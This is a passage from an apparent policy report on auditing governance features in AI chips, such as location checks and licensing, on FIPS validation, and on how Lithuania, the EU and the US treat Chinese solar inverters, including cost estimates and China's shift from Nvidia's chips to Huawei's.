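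NIST, the US standards agency, runs the programme with the Canadian government. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and the programme's officials verify the tests. When US federal agencies need to protect data with cryptography, they have to use validated modules, and they treat data encrypted by anything else as unprotected.

Location checks and licences would rely on keys and signatures, so independent tests of a chip's cryptography are valuable. But the testing laboratory checks whether the cryptographic module meets the standard, and does not search the rest of the chip for an off-switch. A validated product could therefore still contain a hidden function that never uses the module.

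Validation applies to a particular version of a module. NIST can attach conditions to a certificate, such as running the module in an approved mode or fitting seals that show tampering. A company that builds a validated module into a larger product, such as a server containing an H100, cannot call the whole product validated, and NIST gives "no assurance" that the product uses the module correctly.

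The H100's certificate is for Level 2, the second lowest of four. At Level 4, a module must detect attacks that use unusual voltages or temperatures, and must erase its secrets if someone tries to break in (SecureW2, *FIPS 140-3 Explained*). The difference matters for governance because the chip's owner, who has all the time and physical access they need, may be the one trying to extract the key.

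Validation is also slow. The H100 was already on NIST's list of modules under test on 22 February 2024, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*, and validation took almost two and a half years from then. By the time it finished, Nvidia had introduced two newer generations. A module for the newer Vera chip was still under review in early November 2026 (sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*).

### What a credible audit would need

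An audit of a governance feature would have to combine these methods. Parts of it already exist, mostly outside AI chips:

| Requirement | Already practised | Not yet in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Independent examiners | Accredited laboratories test cryptographic modules; US national laboratories have inspected inverters | Examiners whom both Washington and foreign buyers trust, with access to the chip's firmware and design |
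| Sampled units | The US inspection of about 30 inverters, though nobody has published how the laboratories chose them | EU sweeps under the Cyber Resilience Act, from December 2027; random samples of AI chips |
| Logs of every command | All commands to British smart meters pass through one company, which monitors their number | EU activity records, from December 2027; logs of chip licences and refusals that nobody can secretly edit |
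| Review after updates | British meters accept only firmware on an approved list | Independent review of each new version of a chip's governance firmware |

An audit's independence depends partly on who can challenge the result. If someone sends NIST specific technical evidence against a validated module, NIST removes identifying details and forwards the evidence to the laboratory that tested the module. NIST can withdraw the certificate and investigate the laboratory's methods. An audit of a chip feature should have a similar procedure, but a different laboratory should examine the complaint, since the first one would be judging its own work.

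The size of the sample depends on how rare a function the examiners want to rule out. If a fraction *p* of all units contains it, the chance that *n* randomly chosen units all lack it is

*(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>*

To rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a hidden function present in a fraction *p* of units, examiners must inspect roughly 3/*p* units and find it in none of them. Ruling out a function present in one unit in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 clean units, a hundred times as many as the US laboratories inspected. If a buyer suspects that a maker has altered only the chips for one country, examiners should take the sample from that country's deliveries.

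These figures assume that the examiners would recognise the function in any unit that had it. If their method cannot detect it, examining more units does not help. Just watching a large sample of chips on a network may therefore prove less than thoroughly examining one chip's design.

A log of every command, firmware change and change to the list of authorised devices might have settled the argument over the Deye inverters. It could have shown the owners whether Deye acted in November 2024 or an older check took effect. The Cyber Resilience Act's activity records may help in similar disputes, but only if they cover the maker's servers as well as the inverter, because a change to a list on a server might leave no trace in the device.

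A log is convincing only if the company it might embarrass cannot rewrite it. One solution is to include in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that changing or deleting an entry later would break the chain of hashes from that point on. The operator and the licensing authority could also each keep a copy and compare them. Any command that appeared in only one copy would need an explanation.

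Under a licensing scheme, a chip stops when no licence arrives, so the log would have to record every licence request, every refusal and the reason for it, as well as any commands. Even a complete log of the official channel would not reveal a hidden one that bypassed it, so examiners would still have to inspect the firmware.

Updates are the hardest part, because an audit covers only the version that the examiners tested. Soon after Trend Micro's tests, Enphase released firmware that appeared to fix one of the main problems. Many gateways were still running the old version, so one report could no longer describe them all. An update can also add a problem to a device that has passed its audit.

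European law will not require a new assessment after every update. The Commission's July 2026 guidance reduced the risk that routine security fixes would create a heavy compliance burden, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*. The industry had asked for this with good reason, since delaying every fix would leave known flaws open for longer.

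Updates to a chip's governance feature could follow two procedures. Operators could install urgent security fixes immediately and have examiners review them within days, but any change to what the feature can report or control would have to wait for approval. The Cyber Resilience Act supports this division by requiring makers to deliver security fixes separately from new functions where technically feasible. Examiners would still need to compare the old and new source code, because a maker could include a new function in an update labeled a security fix.

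## Excluding the supplier or cutting the connection

Independent audits take a long time to set up, and even a good one can't prove that a device has no hidden functions. Governments that distrust a manufacturer have therefore turned to measures that don't require finding such functions. Lithuania let the equipment stay but cut the manufacturer's connection to it, while the European Commission and the United States have begun to exclude the equipment.

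### Lithuania keeps the inverters

Lithuania's parliament passed its law on 12 November 2024 by 79 votes to 1, with 6 abstentions. The law applies to solar farms, wind farms and batteries with a capacity above 100 kilowatts. The country had more than 1,000 solar and wind farms above that capacity, some with Chinese control systems, according to LRT's *Lithuania passes law to block Chinese access to solar and wind farm* (2024).

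Lithuania no longer allows companies from countries that its National Security Strategy lists as threats, including China, to have access that would let them change a plant's output or switch it on or off. Grid operators may not connect a plant that breaks this rule, according to the European Solar Manufacturing Council's summary, *Lithuanian Parliament bans remote access of companies from China*. pv magazine's *Lithuania bans remote Chinese access to solar, wind, storage devices* (2024) reported that new plants had to comply from 1 May 2025 and existing plants by 1 May 2026.

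Owners may still buy and install Chinese inverters. Lithuania considered banning them from solar and wind farms but dropped the idea, partly because the inverters are cheap (pv Europe's *Lithuania rising cyber attacks test resilience energy networks*). The manufacturer can still supply updates and maintenance, but only through a third party (pv Europe's *Lithuania takes the lead on cybersecurity in solar*).

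The Lithuanian Business Confederation, LVK (2024), objected to the draft because most of the cost would fall on companies that already owned plants. Some had installed them before Lithuania listed China as a threat. While technicians made the changes, the owners would have to stop generating and buy more expensive electricity from the grid. Parliament applied the law to existing plants anyway, but gave their owners a year longer to comply than the builders of new ones.

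The 100-kilowatt threshold leaves out houses, where manufacturers usually have the most access. The law also depends heavily on the third party, because a local company that forwards every update without checking it protects the plant from sudden commands but not from harmful firmware. If a manufacturer had already programmed an inverter to fail on a certain date, cutting the connection would not prevent the failure.

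Still, the law took effect quickly by the standards of energy policy. Plants with Chinese inverters had to comply within 18 months of the vote, and they could keep the inverters until they wore out.

### The European Commission's funding ban

The European Commission took a different approach in April 2026, with interim guidance that bars EU money from solar, wind and battery projects that use inverters from high-risk suppliers, meaning those from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Of these countries, only China sells inverters in large numbers. Pacheco reports in *EU moves to ban high-risk inverters from China over cybersecurity threats* that, according to an EU official, the decision drew on classified and public information from several member states.

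The ban covers grants and loans from all EU programmes, the European Investment Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. According to *EU moves to restrict EU-backed financing for projects using high-risk inverters*, a briefing by the law firm CMS, the ban may also cover commercial bank loans backed by an EU guarantee. The European Investment Bank alone funded about a fifth of the EU's new solar capacity in 2025.

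The guidance covers solar and wind inverters as well as the power conversion systems that connect large batteries to the grid. It exempts neither small equipment nor Chinese-owned factories in Europe, according to ESS News' *EU funding ban on high-risk inverters, including Chinese suppliers, extends to BESS*. However, the IEA expected the ban not to apply to most rooftop systems because they receive no EU money.

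A Commission spokesperson explained the dates in pv magazine's *EU moves to restrict funding for projects using inverters from high-risk suppliers*. Projects that were already in preparation and were connected, or due to be connected, to the EU grid could keep their Chinese inverters if the Commission received notice of them by 1 May 2026 and the request for a decision before 1 November. Projects that could still switch suppliers did not qualify. Projects outside the EU with no link to its grid have until 15 April 2027. The Commission can also grant exceptions, for example if switching would delay a project by more than a year.

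Owners of plants that already have funding do not have to remove their inverters, but CMS warns that the ban may affect a plant later if its owner refinances it with EU-backed money.

The Commission sent the guidance to financial institutions without publishing it, so developers had to work out the rules from press reports and law firms. In *Seeking clarity on the European Commission's funding restrictions*, the industry association SolarPower Europe asked for published guidance, along with impact assessments and transition periods for individual countries.

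Euronews' *EU Commission rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026) reported on 23 September that the Commission had refused to move the November deadline. A draft that emerged the same month would target individual suppliers instead of whole countries (*EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026)). Such a rule could consider a company's conduct, so a Chinese manufacturer that gave up remote access might keep its European customers. However, the Commission would need evidence about each company, and an excluded company might try to sell through a new subsidiary.

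Under the April guidance, the transition period for grid-connected projects ended on 1 November. Developers seeking EU money for a new project must now choose another supplier or obtain an exception, while those using only private money can still use any inverter.

In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would allow it to restrict suppliers because a foreign government might influence them, even if their products had no known technical flaw. The revision could also force owners to phase out equipment already installed, according to PV Tech's *EU’s revised cybersecurity law targets ‘high risk’ suppliers*. The draft would make this compulsory for 5G mobile networks but leaves solar for further assessment (pv magazine's *The real cybersecurity debate around Chinese inverters is only just beginning* (2026)).

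### The American list

On 28 July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications equipment, added foreign-produced inverters to its Covered List of products that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. It had to do so after a group of security agencies convened by the White House sent it a formal finding the day before (FCC, 2026).

The agencies gave two reasons: that relying on foreign inverters could disrupt the American economy, and that the inverters' remote connections could let foreign companies turn them off, collect data or help foreign governments with surveillance. The second concern is about ordinary connections, so it would apply even if nobody had reported hidden radios in 2025.

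Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and new models of foreign-produced inverters can no longer get it. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), the restriction does not affect inverters that people have already bought, and companies may keep selling models that the FCC authorised earlier.

The first definition left some doubt about which inverters the list covered. Stoel Rives' *It Happened* suggested that it might include only those with wireless connections, which would have exempted many large solar farms. In August the Department of War (the Defense Department's new secondary name) decided that wired connections were just as risky. It also removed inverters that cannot feed power into the grid from the list, because any harm from them would be local, as a second notice from the FCC (2026) explains.

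Although the listing names no country, people widely understand its target to be China, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026). But the American and European rules sort manufacturers very differently:

| Inverter | In an EU-funded project | As a new model in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company, made in China | Excluded | Barred without special approval |
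| Chinese-owned company, made where it is sold | Excluded | May be allowed if enough of its components are American |
| German company, made in Germany | Allowed | Barred without special approval |
| American company, made abroad | Allowed | Barred without special approval |

An inverter counts as domestic in the United States if it is made there and American components account for more than 65 percent of the component cost, a threshold that rises to 75 percent in 2029. It also counts if it qualifies for a tax credit for American manufacturing, which excludes products made with significant help from certain foreign companies.

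In both systems, the result does not depend on what the manufacturer can do to the inverter remotely. A German manufacturer that offers full local control needs special approval in America, while a European manufacturer with a poorly secured cloud service can still supply an EU-funded solar farm.

The American approval process does not fill this gap. Applicants must disclose their owners, components and software suppliers, and present a plan to move production to the United States, with quarterly progress reports. Stoel Rives, which calls the process "an onshoring test, not a security audit", found no code audit, no outside check of the firmware and no way to show that nobody can manipulate the inverter remotely.

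The listing could have made inverters already on American roofs less secure, because FCC rules forbid most changes to listed equipment after authorisation, including firmware updates. On the same day as the listing, the agency waived the rule until at least January 2029 for updates that protect consumers, such as security fixes. Manufacturers still cannot make hardware changes, which could become a problem when old components go out of production.

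The listing also shows a shift in the government's approach that *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) describes, from targeting particular high-risk suppliers to targeting entire categories of foreign technology. The EU's September draft would move the other way, from targeting countries to targeting particular suppliers.

### What exclusion costs

The Commission estimates that inverters make up about 5 percent of the cost of a large solar farm and that switching suppliers would raise the total cost by less than 2 percent. The IEA reached a similar figure for large farms. For small systems, it calculated that switching would add 3 to 4 percent to the cost with an ordinary "string" inverter, which serves a row of panels, and about 20 percent with a microinverter or a hybrid inverter that also manages a battery.

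The estimate for large plants may be too high. The IEA compared inverter prices in the EU with prices in China, which were about €12 per kilowatt lower, and divided the difference by a typical project cost of about €675 per kilowatt. But European developers may not pay Chinese domestic prices now. Cormac Gilligan, an analyst at S&P Global, expects inverters from European manufacturers to cost perhaps 10 to 20 percent more. If inverters make up 5 percent of a project's cost, that would add only 0.5 to 1 percent to the total.

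A bigger question is whether other manufacturers can supply enough. The published estimates of Europe's manufacturing capacity are fairly close, but the estimates of demand are not:

| Who gives the estimate | Annual capacity in Europe | Annual demand |
|---|---|---|
| Developers in central and eastern Europe | 82 GW | 120 GW |
| IEA | 95 GW | About 90 GW |
| S&P Global | About 100 GW | About 60 GW |

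The developers' figures come from Balkan Green Energy News' *Investors contractors warn EU Chinese inverters ban jeopardize green energy projects CEE* (2026). The estimates may differ partly because some include batteries or measure a solar farm's capacity differently. S&P Global's figures come from its *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026), which also reports that factories in the United States, the Middle East and India could supply another 100 gigawatts.

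Even if the more optimistic totals are right, factories may not make the models that developers need. The IEA expects such mismatches to delay some projects and raise costs. The developers fear that shortages will be worst for string inverters and for the containerised power conversion systems that large batteries use.

The funding ban will affect only part of this demand. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that about 14 percent of European solar projects and 12 percent of storage projects between 2026 and 2030 will have to find another supplier. For solar, that is more than 28 gigawatts (TaiyangNews' *Wood Mackenzie*). S&P Global estimates around 20 percent of projects. Most of these projects could still go ahead with different inverters.

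The burden would be heaviest in poorer countries, where developers rely more on EU money. Reuters journalists Lefkowitz and Abnett name Romania, the Czech Republic and Greece among the most affected. In July, 36 companies and investors wrote to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, that the ban could slow the region's energy transition and stop it in some markets. According to the letter, uncertainty about the rules was already "freezing financing decisions". The Commission could have reduced that uncertainty by publishing its guidance.

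The European Solar Manufacturing Council welcomed the ban and said its members could meet demand. Supporters also point to a survey of six Western inverter manufacturers, which found that they already had more than 4.4 gigawatts of equipment in Poland and smaller amounts in five other countries in the region. The companies thought they could expand their sales and service operations within about six months, according to the news site Renewable Energy Industry.

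But according to the survey, they would have to expand a lot. Their equipment in all six countries totals about 10 gigawatts, while the developers expect to build 20 to 25 gigawatts of clean energy capacity in the region every year. The comparison is rough, since the developers' figure includes wind farms and covers more countries, and the survey left out other Western manufacturers. Still, a company with a few dozen employees in Poland cannot quickly replace Huawei.

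Not everyone in the region rejects the policy. Jan Krčmář, head of the Czech Solar Association, told S&P Global that he fully understood the reasons for the ban and objected only to "the how and when". He wanted the Commission to study each country and phase in the ban.

China's Ministry of Commerce warned on 8 May that the ban could damage trade, supply chains and Europe's energy transition. The government also complained that the EU had acted "without any factual evidence" (ESS News' *EU funding ban on high-risk inverters, including Chinese suppliers, extends to BESS*). Outsiders cannot settle this point because the Commission has not published the classified part of its evidence. China's chamber of commerce in Brussels asked for "technology neutrality", meaning rules that apply equally to every manufacturer.

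### Whether exclusion makes the grid safer

The developers agree with the Chinese chamber on this point, although they have their own reasons to want cheap inverters. They argue that rules about origin do not make products more secure, but that strict security standards for every manufacturer would. They asked the EU to limit foreign companies' access to inverters after installation, much as Lithuania does.

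The evidence partly supports them. Western inverters have had serious flaws too, and the attackers in Poland did not rely on Chinese inverters. European inverters may also contain Chinese components, which the funding ban does not appear to cover.

SunSpec, an American industry alliance, likewise argues in *How SunSpec Certifications Can Support FCC Compliance* (2026) that well-understood technical controls can deal with the risks while keeping trade open. The white paper promotes SunSpec's own certification, so the alliance would gain from the solution it recommends.

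Some EU officials doubt that limits on access would give enough protection, according to Lefkowitz and Abnett. That doubt is reasonable where the manufacturer itself is the danger, because it writes the firmware, and a local company that passes on an update may not be able to see everything the update does. Using a different manufacturer removes that particular risk.

But the ban applies only to new equipment, so it works slowly. Suppose inverters last 15 years, Europe's more than 200 gigawatts of Chinese-made ones are evenly spread in age, and nobody in Europe buys another. About 13 gigawatts would retire each year, and it would take nearly 15 years for the total to fall below 3 gigawatts, the lowest published estimate of a dangerous amount. The actual ban covers only EU-funded projects, so the total may even grow.

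An EU official called the ban a "first step" when asked about the equipment already in place. In practice, a government can either replace that equipment early, which would cost far more than choosing a different supplier for a new project, or restrict access to it. Even a government that wants to exclude Chinese suppliers therefore needs something like Lithuania's law until the existing equipment is replaced.

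The two approaches are already combined in practice. CMS advises developers seeking EU funding to be ready to prove that they control and record all remote access, whichever inverters they choose. It also suggests contracts that let them switch suppliers if a government later excludes the one they picked.

### Did distrust drive China from Nvidia to Huawei?

The energy dispute suggests that foreign buyers who distrust a control built into American chips may buy from someone else. But most European buyers of solar inverters did not leave their Chinese suppliers voluntarily. S&P Global estimates that Chinese companies still supply more than 80 percent of Europe's inverters, despite years of warnings. It was public authorities, using public money, that began to turn away from these suppliers.

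China's turn from Nvidia's chips to domestic ones, mainly Huawei's, is an imperfect test for AI hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator accused Nvidia of putting back doors in the H20, and Nvidia's sales of the chip soon almost disappeared, but American export limits and Chinese industrial policy were already pushing buyers toward domestic chips.

The export limits explain much of the move from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, even without any distrust of Nvidia. Since October 2022, Chinese companies have been unable to buy Nvidia's best chips legally. Nvidia then designed weaker chips for the Chinese market, and the US government restricted some of those too. A company that expects its supplier to be cut off again has good reason to learn to use Huawei's chips.

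China set up a national investment fund for its chip industry in 2014, more than a decade before the Chip Security Act. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had told state-funded data centre projects to use only domestic AI chips, and had told those less than 30 percent complete to remove any foreign ones. This policy resembles the European funding ban but is harsher, because the EU does not require anyone to remove inverters.

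The second half of 2025 is the best period for separating the causes. Washington had eased its export limits on the H20 by agreeing to let Nvidia sell it again. Demand from China was apparently strong, and Reuters reported in late July that it had led Nvidia to order another 300,000 of the chips. Then the regulator made its accusation, officials urged companies to avoid the chip, and the sales did not recover.

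This suggests that the decisive change came from the Chinese government, not from the export limits or the companies. It does not show whether the officials feared a back door or saw a useful argument for buying Chinese chips, because either motive would have led them to give the same advice.

China's later behaviour suggests that fear of a back door may not have been its main reason. If it had been, China could have asked independent experts to inspect the H20 and allowed its use if they found nothing, but it has published no such inspection. A rule that favours all domestic chips over all foreign ones is also broader than suspicion of one Nvidia product would require.

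The same check can be applied to the inverter rules. The EU still lets Japanese and South Korean companies supply its projects, which supports its claim that it is acting for security. The United States also bars new models from allied countries and makes approval depend on a plan for American production, so its listing looks more like industrial policy. The check is less conclusive for China, because the leading foreign AI chips are all American and China has no friendlier foreign supplier to exempt.

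Smuggling is another reason to doubt that ordinary buyers abandoned Nvidia chips. Smugglers were still taking computers with these chips into China in 2026, which suggests that some buyers there still wanted them. Private companies may worry about American controls and still prefer the faster chip.

So the Chinese case is weak evidence that a control mechanism drives buyers away, especially as nobody has shown that the H20 contained one. It is better evidence that merely proposing such a mechanism can help a government that already wants to replace a foreign supplier, since the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking as one of its reasons.

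Buyers are more likely to reject chips with such a mechanism if they have good alternatives. European solar developers can switch to a non-Chinese inverter for a small increase in the cost of a project. Data centres would find it much harder to give up Nvidia, because Huawei's chips are not as good and American controls on chip-making equipment limit how many Huawei can produce. Most buyers outside China would probably stay with Nvidia for now. Governments and the data centres they fund would leave first, and others could follow as better alternatives appeared.

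### Local control of the channel

A middle option is to keep the foreign equipment but give control of its connection to someone the buyer trusts. Several governments have tried parts of this approach with inverters.

Since 2025, India has required inverters in a subsidised rooftop solar scheme to send data only to servers in India, the IEA reports. The EU has considered a similar condition, which would require cloud services for European infrastructure to be based in the EU to get a security certificate (PV Tech's *EU’s delayed cybersecurity review could have big implications for solar*).

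Who can log in to a server matters more than where it is. If the manufacturer's engineers in China can send commands through a server in Mumbai, an Indian household is as exposed as before, although Indian authorities can inspect the server or shut it down. Lithuania's rule is more direct because it restricts what the foreign company can do, wherever the server is.

An effective version would combine these ideas. A local company would run the server and hold the keys for sending commands. The manufacturer would supply updates, but the local company would test them on a few inverters before installing them widely. The inverters would also have to keep working if the manufacturer's service disappeared. Testing could still miss a hidden function, but the manufacturer could no longer switch off the inverters in a million homes by changing one setting in its cloud.

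Location checks might use a similar arrangement. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia has to prove that its Nvidia chips have not moved. A company approved by both the Malaysian and American governments would run the timing servers in the region. The chips would send it only their identities and signed replies, without the workload data that Fleet Intelligence collects. The company would notify BIS if a chip stopped replying or seemed too far away, and BIS could audit the company's records. An examiner in Malaysia would have to approve any update to the location feature before the data centre installed it.

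This would be harder to agree on than Lithuania's law. The Lithuanian government distrusts a foreign manufacturer but has little reason to suspect solar farm owners, who want their panels to keep running. With AI chips the distrust goes both ways, because Malaysia may fear an American shut-off while Washington fears that a Malaysian data centre will help smugglers. The local company could cover for smugglers if it answered only to Malaysia, but Malaysia would gain very little from a company that answered only to Washington.

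Joint control of location checks is possible because a mistake does limited damage. If the two governments disagree about a missing chip, the other chips keep working while officials investigate. Joint control of licences is more difficult. A local company that could sign licences alone could also license smuggled chips, but if every licence also needed an American signature, Washington could still stop the data centre by refusing to sign. A foreign buyer who fears this would be reassured only if other parties could renew the licences without Washington. Export officials would then have to accept that they could not stop the chips on their own.
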